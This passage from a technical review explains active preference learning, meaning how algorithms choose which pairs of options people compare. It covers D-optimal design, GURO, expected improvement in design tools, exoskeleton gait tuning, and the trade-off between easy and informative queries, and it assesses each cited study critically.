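The sum runs over all the queries so far. The inverse of $M$ describes how uncertain the weights are, and one can picture the plausible weights as a cloud. D-optimal design chooses the pair that increases the determinant of $M$ the most, because this shrinks the volume of the cloud the most. A new query multiplies the determinant by

$$1 + p(1-p)\,v, \qquad v = z^\top M^{-1} z$$

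Here $v$ is the variance of the estimated difference in utility, and $p(1-p)$ is the information one answer gives about that difference. This information is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and 0.09 when $p$ is 90%.

For pair A, the difference is zero under both hypotheses, so $v$ is zero and the query would give no information. For pair B, the difference is either 2.2 or −2.2, which gives a variance of 4.8 and a score of 0.25 × 4.8 = 1.2. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, half the base-2 logarithm of the multiplier approximates the information gain. Here this is 0.57 bits, close to the exact value of 0.53. The two rules therefore often favour the same pairs, but D-optimal design needs only one fitted model.

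One weakness is that $p$ depends on the weights the algorithm is trying to learn, so poor early estimates lead to poor choices of pairs. The matrix also has no inverse until the answers cover every feature, so the algorithm needs some random queries or a prior assumption to get started. Finally, $v$ grows with the square of the feature differences, which pushes the algorithm toward extreme pairs, such as the shortest reply against the longest.

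### Why ordering items requires some noisy comparisons

Comparing the pair that is most informative about the weights may add little information about the order of the items. Suppose the model estimates that the items in pair C are equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in the difference. In pair D, it estimates a difference of 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the better item should win 90% of the time. D-optimal design scores pair C at 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.04 and pair D at 0.09 × 0.8² = 0.058, so it chooses D. But another answer on pair D would mainly refine the size of the difference, because the order of its items is already almost certain, while the order of the items in pair C is still unknown.

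Bergström, Carlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, derived an upper bound on the share of pairs that a fitted model puts in the wrong order. They then designed a selection rule, GURO, to reduce that bound. It gives each pair the score

$$p(1-p)\sqrt{v}$$

which is roughly the standard deviation of the predicted probability. Pair C scores 0.10 and pair D 0.072, so GURO chooses C. Compared with D-optimal design, it gives more weight to near ties, because the model has to estimate a small difference very precisely to get its sign right. It still ignores pairs like A, where there is nothing left to learn. Someone who only wants the best item needs different rules again, such as expected improvement.

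Bergström and colleagues compared GURO with random selection, an information-gain rule and other methods on four sets of items.

| Items to order | Number of items | Source of answers | Stored comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by age | 200 | Simulation | none |
| Distorted images, by clarity | 100 | People | 27,730 |
| Political advertisements, by negativity | 935 | People | 9,528 |
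| Faces, by age | 6,072 | People | 110,349 |

On the X-rays, information gain improved the order about as fast as GURO at first but then levelled off, most likely because it avoided noisy pairs. With human answers and a model that used only the items' features, information gain ended up with more errors than random selection. GURO did at least as well as every other method in all four tests, though for the distorted images the choice of method made only a modest difference. Choosing pairs by $v$ alone, without the factor for noise, did significantly worse than random selection on some problems.

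For the advertisements and faces, the type of model seems to have mattered at least as much as the selection rule. Models that used only features quickly found a rough order and then stopped improving, because the features did not capture everything people judged. A method that learned a separate score for each item improved slowly but steadily. A hybrid, which starts from the features and adds a correction for each item, learned quickly and kept improving. When the researchers added 3,072 new faces after 10,000 comparisons, errors rose sharply for the method with separate scores, moderately for the hybrid and only slightly for the features-only model.

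In the tests with human answers, the algorithm could choose only from pairs that people had already judged, and it received their earlier answers. For the faces, these pairs were less than 1% of the 18 million possible. This limit probably makes active selection look less useful than it would be if the algorithm could choose any pair.

### Savings in image quality tests

Image quality researchers have sets of stored votes on every pair, so replaying them lets the algorithm choose any pair. Mohammadi and Ascenso (2023), in *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology*, used two such sets of human votes, one with 16 distorted versions of each image and one with 10 distorted versions of each video. They also used a simulated set in which they reversed 10% of the answers. They compared the scores from a limited number of votes with those from all the votes.

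With 10% of the votes that a full test with 15 people would need, the active methods produced scores whose correlations with the full scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 and were mostly above 0.9. With 35%, the correlations for most methods were close to 1. These correlations are somewhat too high because the full scores include the votes the algorithms used.

The 90% saving is relative to asking 15 people about every pair, and random selection would save much of that too. For the 16 versions of an image, 10% of the votes is 180, or an average of one and a half per pair. No method was best at every budget, but three methods based on information gain beat random selection. A fourth active method, designed to give less weight to unreliable annotators, did not.

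Information gain may have done better here than in Bergström and colleagues' tests because these models estimated a separate score for every item. With more unknown scores to estimate, the algorithm has more to learn from noisy pairs and is less likely to avoid them. Information gain's tendency to level off was also less noticeable with the hybrid model in those earlier tests.

Hybrid-MST, one of the successful methods, can choose a whole batch of pairs at once, so many annotators can work at the same time. It combines information gain with a spanning tree, a set of $n-1$ pairs that links all $n$ items. Choosing only the pairs with the highest scores could produce a batch of near-duplicates.

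### Starting without any answers

Every rule that relies on the current model works poorly at the start, before the model has any answers to learn from. This is called the cold-start problem. Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli (2025), in *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains*, cite benchmarks in which random selection beat well-known active methods when the budget for answers was small.

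To address this, the researchers give the model a rough order of the items before anyone answers a query. They use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the features that varies most across the items. In data on household welfare, for example, income, education and housing tend to rise together, so this sum may be a crude measure of welfare. The researchers order the items by this sum and train the first model on that order.

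The researchers tested this on credit scores, football players' prices, national happiness, household welfare and students' grades. A simulation based on the Bradley–Terry model produced all the answers. Before receiving any answers, the preference model predicted between 79% and 87% of test pairs correctly. The researchers then added between 50 and 800 answers, choosing the pairs by uncertainty sampling, and repeated the experiment 40 times. On all five data sets, this model was more accurate than models that started from nothing, whether those chose pairs by uncertainty sampling or at random.

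The experiment doesn't show how much of this advantage came from choosing the pairs, because the researchers did not combine the head start with random selection. The head start alone might account for most of it. The method also depends on the features having one dominant pattern that matches what people value, which is plausible for measures of wealth but much less so for essays or chatbot replies. Principal component analysis does not identify which end of the scale is better, so someone has to supply that information.

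### What random pairs cannot teach

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) proved in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that an algorithm can sometimes learn things through active selection that it never would through random selection. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. They distinguish between predicting people's answers to new pairs and finding the weights.

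If annotators make no mistakes, random pairs are enough for prediction. The number of answers needed is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about twice as many answers. When answers are noisy, this guarantee fails if pairs can be arbitrarily close to ties, but a weaker form holds if the pairs are reasonably varied.

Even an unlimited number of error-free answers about random pairs may not be enough to find the weights. Suppose that in every pair one chatbot reply is both more accurate and clearer than the other. Annotators will choose that reply whether they care more about accuracy or clarity, so their answers don't show how much weight they give each quality. The model will still predict their choices perfectly for such pairs, but it may choose wrongly when one reply is more accurate and the other is clearer.

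An algorithm that can design its own pairs can find the weights from few answers. Let $w$ be the weight on accuracy and $1-w$ the weight on clarity. The algorithm first offers a choice between one extra point of accuracy and one extra point of clarity. If the annotator chooses accuracy, $w$ is above 0.5. It then offers one point of accuracy against three of clarity, and if the annotator chooses accuracy again, $w$ is above 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers determine $w$ to within 0.004. With $m$ features and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the number of answers needed grows like $m \log(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon)$.

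This method needs many more answers when they are noisy, because each step brings the pair closer to a tie. Ge and colleagues ask the annotator each query many times and take the majority answer. The number of repeats is proportional to $1/(p-\tfrac12)^2$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. Detecting a 51% preference therefore takes about 100 times as many answers as detecting a 60% preference. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful if the same person answers every time.

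Noise can make random pairs more useful. Suppose one reply is two points better on accuracy and one point better on clarity, so its utility is higher by $2w + (1-w) = 1 + w$. An annotator who never makes mistakes always chooses it, whatever the value of $w$, so those choices give no information about $w$. But if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and choose it 82% of the time, the difference in utility must be about 1.5, and $w$ about 0.5. Zhu and colleagues showed that random pairs can reveal the weights under this model if the pairs vary enough on every feature. The gap between random and active selection is therefore widest when the pairs are very one-sided or when nobody knows how the noise behaves.

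### Pairs that no real item matches

Designing the ideal pair is useful only if someone can produce it. Jamieson and Nowak give the example of an eye test, where the doctor can offer almost any lens and ask whether it is better or worse than the last. Market researchers can likewise describe a phone plan with any combination of prices.

Text is much harder because the features of an essay or a chatbot reply are often hundreds of numbers from a neural network, and there may be no sensible text with the required combination. Ge and colleagues assume that the algorithm can find an item to match any set of features. They acknowledge that people may be unable to make sense of artificial queries, but they point to research in which artificial texts worked as training examples for classifying text. Invented pairs may also differ from the ones the model will later judge, so a model that learns someone's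 taste from them could be wrong about ordinary text.

Choosing the most useful pair from a large pool of real items avoids both problems. The pool doesn't need to contain a perfect pair, because a 60/40 split loses only about 4% of the information in an ideal query, by Pallone and colleagues' formula. Scoring every pair takes a lot of computing when there are thousands of items, but in one experiment Bergström and colleagues scored only a random sample of the pairs at each step and noticed no loss of performance.

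## Finding one good option in an interactive tool

A designer choosing a finish for a computer-generated teapot needs one that looks right. Comparing the 400th-best finish with the 500th wastes the designer's time, because their order doesn't affect the result. A patient adjusting a walking aid or a shopper looking for a flight also needs just one good option. In these cases the annotator is also the person who will use the result, and the algorithm only has to find an option near the top. Information gain suits this goal poorly because it also rewards learning about bad options.

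### A gallery of materials

In *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh (2007) built a tool for artists who want a computer-generated surface to look like a particular material. The rendering software has parameters, such as the "Fresnel reflectance coefficient", that few artists understand and that affect each other's results. The tool hides these parameters and shows two pictures of a sphere with different surfaces, and the artist clicks on the better one.

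After each click, the tool updates its estimate of the artist's utility for every possible surface. There are infinitely many surfaces, so it can't learn a separate utility for each. It uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. Before any clicks, the utility of each surface follows a bell curve, and the utilities of two surfaces are more strongly correlated the closer their parameter settings are. Yang and Klabjan (2018), in *Bayesian active learning for choice models with deep Gaussian processes*, give a common formula for this, in which the correlation is

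$$e^{-D^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the two settings and $\ell$ is a length scale that the researcher chooses. If $\ell$ is 0.2 and each parameter runs from 0 to 1, surfaces 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.88 and surfaces 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.04. A click therefore provides much information about similar surfaces but almost none about distant ones.

The Thurstone model gives the probability of each recorded click for any given set of utilities. The tool combines these probabilities with the Gaussian process and approximates the result with a new bell curve for each surface, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Brochu and colleagues first tried to fit settings such as the length scale to the clicks too, but they had too few clicks, so they chose these settings by judgement.

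The tool then picks the next surface by expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a surface would beat the current best. A surface that turns out worse counts as zero, not as a loss, because the artist can keep the current best. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the estimated utility of the current best, then

$$EI = (\mu - \mu_{\max})\,\Phi(d) + s\,\varphi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu - \mu_{\max}}{s}$$

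where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the area below $d$ and the height at $d$ of a standard bell curve. Suppose the current best has an estimated utility of 2.0 and the tool is considering three others:

| Surface | Estimated utility | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the current best | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Quite promising, little explored | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
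| Probably poor, least explored | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.02 |

Expected improvement favours the promising surface. Maximum variance, which always picks the option with the most uncertain utility, would choose the one that is probably poor. In practice, the tool begins with unfamiliar surfaces and moves towards variations on the artist's favourites as uncertainty falls.

### The user study

Brochu and colleagues tested the tool on five people, using 38 real materials. In each trial, the participant saw a picture of a target material and clicked whichever of two other pictures looked more like it, until the target appeared. One picture always showed the material the model currently ranked highest. The other came from expected improvement, maximum variance, or a Latin hypercube, a random design that spreads its samples evenly over each parameter's range. There were 50 trials per method, and neither the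 participants nor the experimenter knew which method was in use.

Participants needed 8.6 clicks on average with expected improvement, 17.9 with maximum variance and 18.4 with the random design. If the tool had shown one new material per click in random order, the target would have appeared after about 19.5 clicks on average, so maximum variance and the random design were hardly better than that. Brochu and colleagues suspect that maximum variance did badly because it tends to pick materials with extreme parameter values, which provide little information about the rest.

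The known target gave every trial a clear end and a correct answer, but it also made the task artificial. Participants judged similarity to a picture in front of them, so their goal couldn't change and they knew at once when they had reached it. An artist with only a vague idea may change their mind after seeing the options, and can't be sure whether a better surface is still to come. The tool could also have shown all 38 materials on one page. Brochu and colleagues acknowledge that the task was unrealistic as a test of the tool and say they wanted to test the selection rule.

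They also ran simulations in which a mathematical function stood in for the artist's taste. With two parameters, expected improvement had a smaller error after 20 queries than maximum variance had after 50. It also kept improving with four parameters. With six, neither method came close to the best setting within 50 queries, and the researchers considered more than 50 unacceptable for a real user.

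The number of regions to explore grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Dividing each parameter's range into five parts gives 25 regions for two parameters and 15,625 for six. The test functions were also hard to search, with nine peaks for two parameters and, by the same pattern, 729 for six. People's tastes may well be smoother than these functions, in which case the simulation was too pessimistic.

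### Whether comparing was the reason

Brochu and colleagues gave two reasons, both from earlier literature, for asking for comparisons. A person's rating scale can drift during a session, and people are good at comparing and find it less of a mental burden. All three methods in the user study used comparisons, so the study shows the benefit of expected improvement but doesn't test whether comparing is better than rating.

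Ou and colleagues tested this in a study carried out by 2022 and published in 2026. They analysed data from 360 people, 60 for each of six interfaces, who adjusted either computer-generated summaries of news articles or the colours of photographs. The first four rounds used settings spread over the whole range. An algorithm then chose the settings, and participants could stop when satisfied or continue for up to 20 rounds.

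In both tasks, people who rated one result at a time went through significantly more rounds than people who compared two. However, those comparing saw two results per round, so they had more chances to find one they liked. The two groups also had different algorithms, although the researchers had found in simulations that they performed about equally well. The evidence on satisfaction is unclear because, for the summaries, the paper's text reports no significant difference between the groups but its table reports one. Showing more than two options made each round longer and, in most comparisons, did not significantly change the number of rounds.

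Comparisons may not be much less efficient than ratings for finding one good option. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) proved in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal option grows at the same rate as the number of numerical scores. Because this result covers only the growth rate, comparing could still take, say, one and a half times as many answers.

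### Avoiding an early favourite

Expected improvement is calculated only one query ahead, so it can lead to too many queries about variations of an early favourite while a better option lies elsewhere. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) makes this criticism of Brochu's approach. Bayesian optimization methods choose each trial using a probabilistic model of the earlier ones, and "preferential" means that the model learns from choices instead of measurements.

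González and colleagues model the chance that each option would beat each of the others. They then score each option by its average chance of winning. An option with a 90% chance of beating half of the others and a 60% chance of beating the rest scores 75%. The option with the highest score is the best guess so far.

González and colleagues recommend a form of Thompson sampling to choose the first member of the next pair. The algorithm draws one function at random from those that fit the answers so far and picks the option that would be best if that function were true. Early in a session the draws differ widely, so the algorithm tries many kinds of option. Later the draws are mostly similar, and it concentrates on the best region. They report that their approach found the best option with far fewer comparisons than earlier methods. Their running example is a mathematical function with a known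 best point, so it is unclear how many comparisons the approach would save for a person with less consistent tastes.

### Sliders and galleries

Other researchers changed the question so that each answer would give more information. *Computational Design with Crowds* (Koyama and Igarashi, 2020) describes a 2017 method that replaces the pair of pictures with a slider. One end of the slider is the current best setting and the other is the setting with the highest expected improvement. The person drags the slider until the picture looks best, which can be at a mixture of the two settings, and the algorithm records that the chosen point is better than both ends.

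Koyama and Igarashi used this to enhance photographs with six colour parameters. In each of 15 rounds, the system showed seven online workers the same slider and took the median position once at least five had answered. At 5 cents per answer, one photograph cost $5.25, and the published examples took 68 minutes on average. Other workers preferred these results to the originals and to automatic enhancement by two commercial programs. Runs that started from three different random sliders produced similar photographs within four or five rounds. However, the method finds a look that the crowd likes on average, which may not be what a particular designer wants.

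*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) extended the slider to a two-dimensional gallery. The person sees a grid of 25 versions of a photograph, with the current best in the middle, and clicks on the most attractive one. The grid then shows finer variations around that version. After four clicks, the algorithm records that the final choice is better than the centre and the four corners of the original grid, and it builds a new gallery around that choice.

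In a small study, five students and a researcher each enhanced two photographs with 12 colour parameters, pressing a button when they were satisfied. This took 5.4 rounds on average, excluding one task in which the participant never pressed the button. Each round took 14.8 seconds, so a typical photograph required about 80 seconds and 21 clicks. The study used twice as many parameters as the simulation in which Brochu's method failed, but its standard was lower, because participants only had to be satisfied and nobody checked whether a much better version existed. One participant was happy with the original photograph.

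The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed. In simulations, galleries beat sliders at every stage. Galleries chosen by expected improvement also beat random ones, but the difference took between one and ten rounds to become significant, depending on the test function. Since the participants were satisfied after about five rounds, random galleries might have served them almost as well. Much of the benefit may have come from seeing many versions at once.

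One participant reported choosing "based on criteria that I didn't have at the beginning". Developing new criteria is useful in a design tool, but it conflicts with the model's assumption that the person's utilities stay the same. Koyama and colleagues suggest letting people discard earlier answers when their taste changes. They also point out that a gallery works only for things people can judge at a glance, which rules out sounds.

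### Tuning a walking exoskeleton

A person choosing among 25 ways of walking in a robotic exoskeleton has to try them one at a time and remember how the last one felt. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) therefore asked people to compare each gait with the one just before it. With this method, 20 trials give up to 19 comparisons, while using a new pair of trials for each comparison would give only 10. The researchers didn't ask about older gaits because people had difficulty remembering more than two.

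The wearer could also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step. The algorithm treated the suggested gait as better than the current one, even though the wearer had not tried it. Three able-bodied people used this method to choose among 15 step lengths. After 20 trials, each walked with the step lengths the model had rated best, average and worst for them, without knowing which was which. All three ranked them in the same order as the model, which had a 1 in 216 probability of happening by chance.

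*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to six parameters, including step length, width and duration. Ten values for each parameter would give a million gaits, far too many for the algorithm to update its estimates for all of them between trials. The new algorithm instead uses Thompson sampling to choose only among the gaits it has already recorded and those along one random line through the current best.

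Six able-bodied people each completed 30 trials, and the whole test took about an hour. Each then compared the gait the model predicted they would like best with four random gaits. The predicted gait won 20 of the 24 comparisons. It won all four for four people, three for another and one for the last. Beating a random gait is fairly easy and doesn't show that the predicted gait was close to the best. Neither study included people who tried gaits in random order, so the number of trials saved is unknown.

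The suggestions probably helped, since they sped up learning in simulations. But in the six-parameter simulations, the algorithm received only suggestions that were improvements, and a person's guess about an untried gait will sometimes be wrong. The method is intended for people with limited mobility, and the researchers expect people with paraplegia to prefer different gaits than the able-bodied volunteers did.

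### Starting from earlier answers

Most of these tools begin each session with no information about what people like. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2025) uses preference models from earlier users to help choose which options to show a new user. Models that better match the new user's choices have more influence. All the earlier models lose influence during the session, so the final result depends on the new user's own answers.

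Participants used a gallery like Koyama's to give photographs a particular look, such as "warm". They needed 9.5 rounds on average without data from earlier users, 7.4 (8 in the paper's abstract) when earlier users had worked on different looks, and 5.9 when those users had worked on the same look. For lighting a virtual room, earlier data reduced the average from 6.9 rounds to 4.1. The 9.5 rounds without earlier data are far more than the 5.4 in Koyama and colleagues' study, which used a similar interface, so these counts depend heavily on the task and on when people decide to stop.

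The savings of roughly 40% for a familiar look also leave out the time that earlier users spent, so the method is worthwhile only if many people want similar things. Weighting the earlier users individually also matters, because people can have opposite tastes. In the six-parameter exoskeleton study, most people's choices fitted a measure that rewards dynamic walking, while one person's fitted a measure that rewards keeping the body balanced over the feet. An average of the other five would have given that person a poor starting point.

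Yang and Klabjan propose learning shoppers' preferences from their behaviour instead of asking them. If a traveller clicks on one flight offer and ignores another, an airline can record this as a comparison and use it to choose the next offer. This adds almost no work for the traveller, but the comparisons are less reliable than deliberate choices, since the traveller may never have noticed the other offer.

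## Choosing questions that are informative and still easy to answer

A household robot that clears plates needs to know how fast its owner wants it to move. Suppose the ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. An algorithm that tries to halve the possibilities with each answer may ask whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1. If the owner always chose the speed closer to their ideal, the answer would rule out half the range. But a real owner can hardly tell the two speeds apart, so they will answer almost at random.

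The example comes from *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019). Suppose the owner's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and utility falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the ideal speed. An owner who wants 2 m/s then picks 4.9 over 5.1 m/s only 55% of the time, and the query yields about 0.007 bits of information on average. A choice between 3 and 7 m/s also tests whether the ideal is above or below 5 m/s, but it yields 0.70 bits on average.

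An algorithm can't always avoid near ties, though, because it may need them to put items in order, as in Bergström and colleagues' tests.

### Why volume removal can pick two identical options

Bıyık and colleagues were criticising volume removal, a popular rule for choosing queries in robotics. The robot assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features, such as its speed and its distance from obstacles, and keeps a probability for each possible set of weights. After an answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that those weights would have produced that answer. This shrinks the total, or volume, and the rule picks the query with the largest expected shrinkage. For two options, the expected shrinkage is

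$$1 - \bar p^{\,2} - (1-\bar p)^2$$

where $\bar p$ is the average predicted chance of choosing the first option. The highest possible value is 0.5, when $\bar p$ is 50%.

If the two options are identical, every set of weights predicts a 50% chance of each answer, so either answer halves the probability of every set. The volume shrinks as much as possible, but the robot learns nothing because no set of weights becomes more likely relative to the others. With two options, volume removal ranks pairs in the same order as uncertainty sampling and so has the same weakness.

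Bıyık and colleagues proved that the rule for choosing queries always gives its top score to a pair of identical options. They think the rule had worked in practice only because the top-scoring pair is hard to find, so the search usually stops at another pair that scores well.

Bıyık and colleagues interpret information gain as the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. The two are equal when the options are identical, so the query scores zero. The best queries are ones that each person could answer with confidence but that people with different preferences would answer differently.

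### The user study

In simulations of four robot tasks, each with 100 simulated users, information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both rules on people. Fifteen participants answered queries about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered queries about a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 queries from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen them. After every query, they rated from 1 to 7 how easy the choice was and said whether they could tell the options apart.

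Participants rated the queries from information gain as easier than those from volume removal in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal also gave them several pairs they could not tell apart, which information gain largely avoided. This difference was statistically significant for the car and the tossing robot but not for the real arm. The paper presents the average ratings and the counts only in a bar chart, so the direction of these results is clearer than their size. In the two simulated tasks, participants also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned through information gain.

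The user study did not include randomly selected queries. In the simulations, information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection. The study therefore shows that volume removal selects unusually hard questions, but it does not show that information gain selects easier questions than random selection does.

Information gain also depends on a correct model of what people can perceive. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) describes a robot system that chose the pairs for which the predictions of several reward models differed most. The two items in these pairs often looked identical to people, so the researchers let annotators skip difficult queries and added more randomly chosen ones.

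### Letting people say "about equal"

Skipping a query avoids a random answer but discards what the annotator noticed, which is that the two options are close. Bıyık and colleagues therefore also modelled an "about equal" answer. The chance of choosing A becomes

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\delta-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

where $\delta$ represents the smallest difference the person can perceive. The formula for B is the same with the utilities swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With $\delta = 1$, a person facing an exact tie says "about equal" 46% of the time. If A's utility is higher by 2, they choose A 73% of the time, B 5% and "about equal" 22%. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, they would wrongly choose B 12% of the time.

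In the simulations, the "about equal" option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. When the researchers discarded the "about equal" answers, learning slowed in three of the four tasks, so those answers were informative. The option still helped when $\delta$ varied between simulated users and the algorithm had to estimate it. But participants in the user study always had to choose one of the two alternatives, so these benefits are untested on people.

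*DAPPER* (2025) provides some evidence that people know when they can't tell two options apart. Participants were asked which of two robot behaviours was closer to a given target, so each query had a correct answer. They judged about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they did choose, more than 80% of their answers were correct, even for very similar pairs.

In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show the annotator two pairs of robot movements. The annotator says which pair is easier to tell apart, then gives a preference for that pair only. If A and B are easier to tell apart than C and D, the algorithm infers that the difference in utility between A and B is larger. Ordinary comparisons don't directly reveal how strong a preference is. In their experiments, the method showed the most promise on classical control problems, a standard set of simple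 simulated tasks.

Feng and colleagues expect this to reduce mental effort, but the annotator has to watch four movements to give one preference. The inference about strength can also fail when a pair is hard to compare because of trade-offs, as in Shubatt and Yang's experiments.

### Pairs that are too different

In the example of the household robot, a choice between 0 and 10 m/s would yield 0.76 bits, slightly more than a choice between 3 and 7. But an owner who wants 4 m/s would have to choose between a robot that stands still and one that sprints, and might have no clear preference. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, propose a model in which people are unsure about such pairs as well as about near ties. The chance of choosing A is a logistic function of

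$$\frac{b-a}{\sigma_0\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the squared distances of options A and B from the person's ideal, and $\sigma_0$ sets the amount of noise. The model assumes that people judge options less precisely the further they are from the ideal. For an owner who wants 4 m/s, with $\sigma_0 = 0.5$, the two models give these chances of choosing the better speed:

| Speeds offered | Bradley–Terry model | Nadagouda and colleagues' model |
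|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 m/s | 55% | 63% |
| 3 and 7 m/s | 88% | 85% |
| 0 and 10 m/s | 88% | 73% |

One algorithm designs a pair of options centred on its best estimate of the person's ideal. The options are a moderate distance apart in the direction where that estimate is most uncertain. If the options must be real items, the algorithm searches for a pair close to the designed one.

Nadagouda and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data, stored preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and a simulated wheeled robot. On the summaries, it predicted preferences about as well as a method that scores every available pair, and it chose each query much faster. They did not measure how confident people were about pairs at different distances, so the link between distance and confidence is an assumption. Their formula also depends on how far the options are from the ideal, not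 on how different they are from each other. If one of the speeds were exactly 4 m/s, the formula would predict that the owner chooses it 88% of the time, however extreme the other was. The model therefore describes how hard it is to choose between two bad options better than how hard it is to compare two very different ones.

### Asking only about differences that matter

Some hard questions are also unnecessary. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a busy hall in 60 seconds or go around it in 90. Its owner dislikes having it in the hall, and the algorithm represents this dislike as a penalty in seconds. The detour is better whenever the penalty is above 30 seconds, so finding out whether the penalty is 60 or 80 seconds would not change the choice.

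*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) chooses queries by how bad it would be to get the behaviour wrong. If the true penalty for crossing the hall is 90 seconds, crossing counts as 150 seconds and the detour as 90, a ratio of 1.67. If the penalty is zero, the detour takes 1.5 times as long as crossing. The rule adds the two ratios, giving less weight to penalties that earlier answers have made unlikely, and shows the owner the pair of routes with the highest total. Because each route would be a bad mistake for someone who wanted the other, the owner should find the choice fairly easy.

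Wilde and colleagues compared this rule with Bıyık and colleagues' information gain in three simulated tasks, each repeated 200 times with ten queries.

| Task | Correct answers, maximum regret | Correct answers, information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | 94% | 84% |
| Driving, more features | 96% | 92% |
| Finding a route, 19 features | 99% | 99% |

By the tenth query, the two rules had learned about equally good behaviour in the simpler driving task. In the route task, maximum regret found the best route in nearly every run after five queries. After eight queries, the routes from information gain still had a cost about 15% higher than the best routes, on average. Wilde and colleagues used simulated users rather than real people. These users made fewer mistakes when the difference in cost was larger, so the questions chosen by maximum regret, which looks for large differences,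 were bound to seem easy.

### Why exact preferences still require hard questions

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They studied what an observer can learn by watching someone make decisions, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. A doctor who wants to minimise expected harm treats a patient if the probability of a heart attack is above a threshold $c$. The threshold is lower for a doctor who worries more about missing a heart attack than about treating someone unnecessarily.

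If every patient either clearly is or clearly isn't having a heart attack, all doctors will make the same decisions, and no number of decisions will reveal $c$. The observer needs patients whose probability is close to the threshold. For these patients, treating and not treating have almost the same expected harm, so the decision is a near tie. To estimate $c$ to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of failure of at most $\alpha$, it is enough to see

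$$\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common patients near the threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then $p_c = 1$, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

This result and Bıyık and colleagues' can both be true because they depend on different assumptions about errors. Laidlaw and Russell's doctor is unsure about the patient but applies the same threshold every time. If the doctor treats a patient with a 31% chance of a heart attack, the threshold can't be above 31%. An annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model answers near ties almost at random, so a single such answer shows very little.

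Laidlaw and Russell also mean something different by an easy decision than Bıyık and colleagues do. In Laidlaw and Russell's obvious cases, everyone decides the same way. Choosing queries by information gain excludes such cases too, because the model can already predict the answer. The queries that Bıyık and colleagues recommend are easy for each person, but people with different preferences answer them differently.

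Queries like that run out as the model becomes more precise. Suppose the household robot has narrowed its owner's ideal speed down to either 4 or 6 m/s. It can ask about 3 and 7 m/s, which the owner will answer correctly 88% of the time, and the majority of three independent answers will be right 96% of the time. If the remaining possibilities are 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, the owner will answer the same query correctly only 55% of the time, and no other pair of speeds does noticeably better. The robot would then need about 270 answers for 95% confidence, whereas one answer would be enough if the owner were perfectly consistent. A 0.2 m/s difference in how fast the robot carries plates probably doesn't justify asking that many questions.

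### Information per second

Hard questions may also take longer to answer, and so do questions with more to read. An algorithm can take this into account by dividing the information gain of each query by the time it is likely to take. Suppose it can choose among three pairs of chatbot replies:

| Pair | Information gain | Time to answer | Information per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long, detailed replies | 0.50 bits | 60 s | 0.0083 bits |
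| Two short replies | 0.30 bits | 20 s | 0.0150 bits |
| A short reply and an obviously bad one | 0.05 bits | 10 s | 0.0050 bits |

The long replies give the most information per answer but lose to the short ones per second. In ten minutes, an annotator could answer ten queries like the first, for 5 bits in total, or 30 like the second, for 9 bits. (These totals assume that each new query is as informative as the last, which becomes less realistic as the model learns.)

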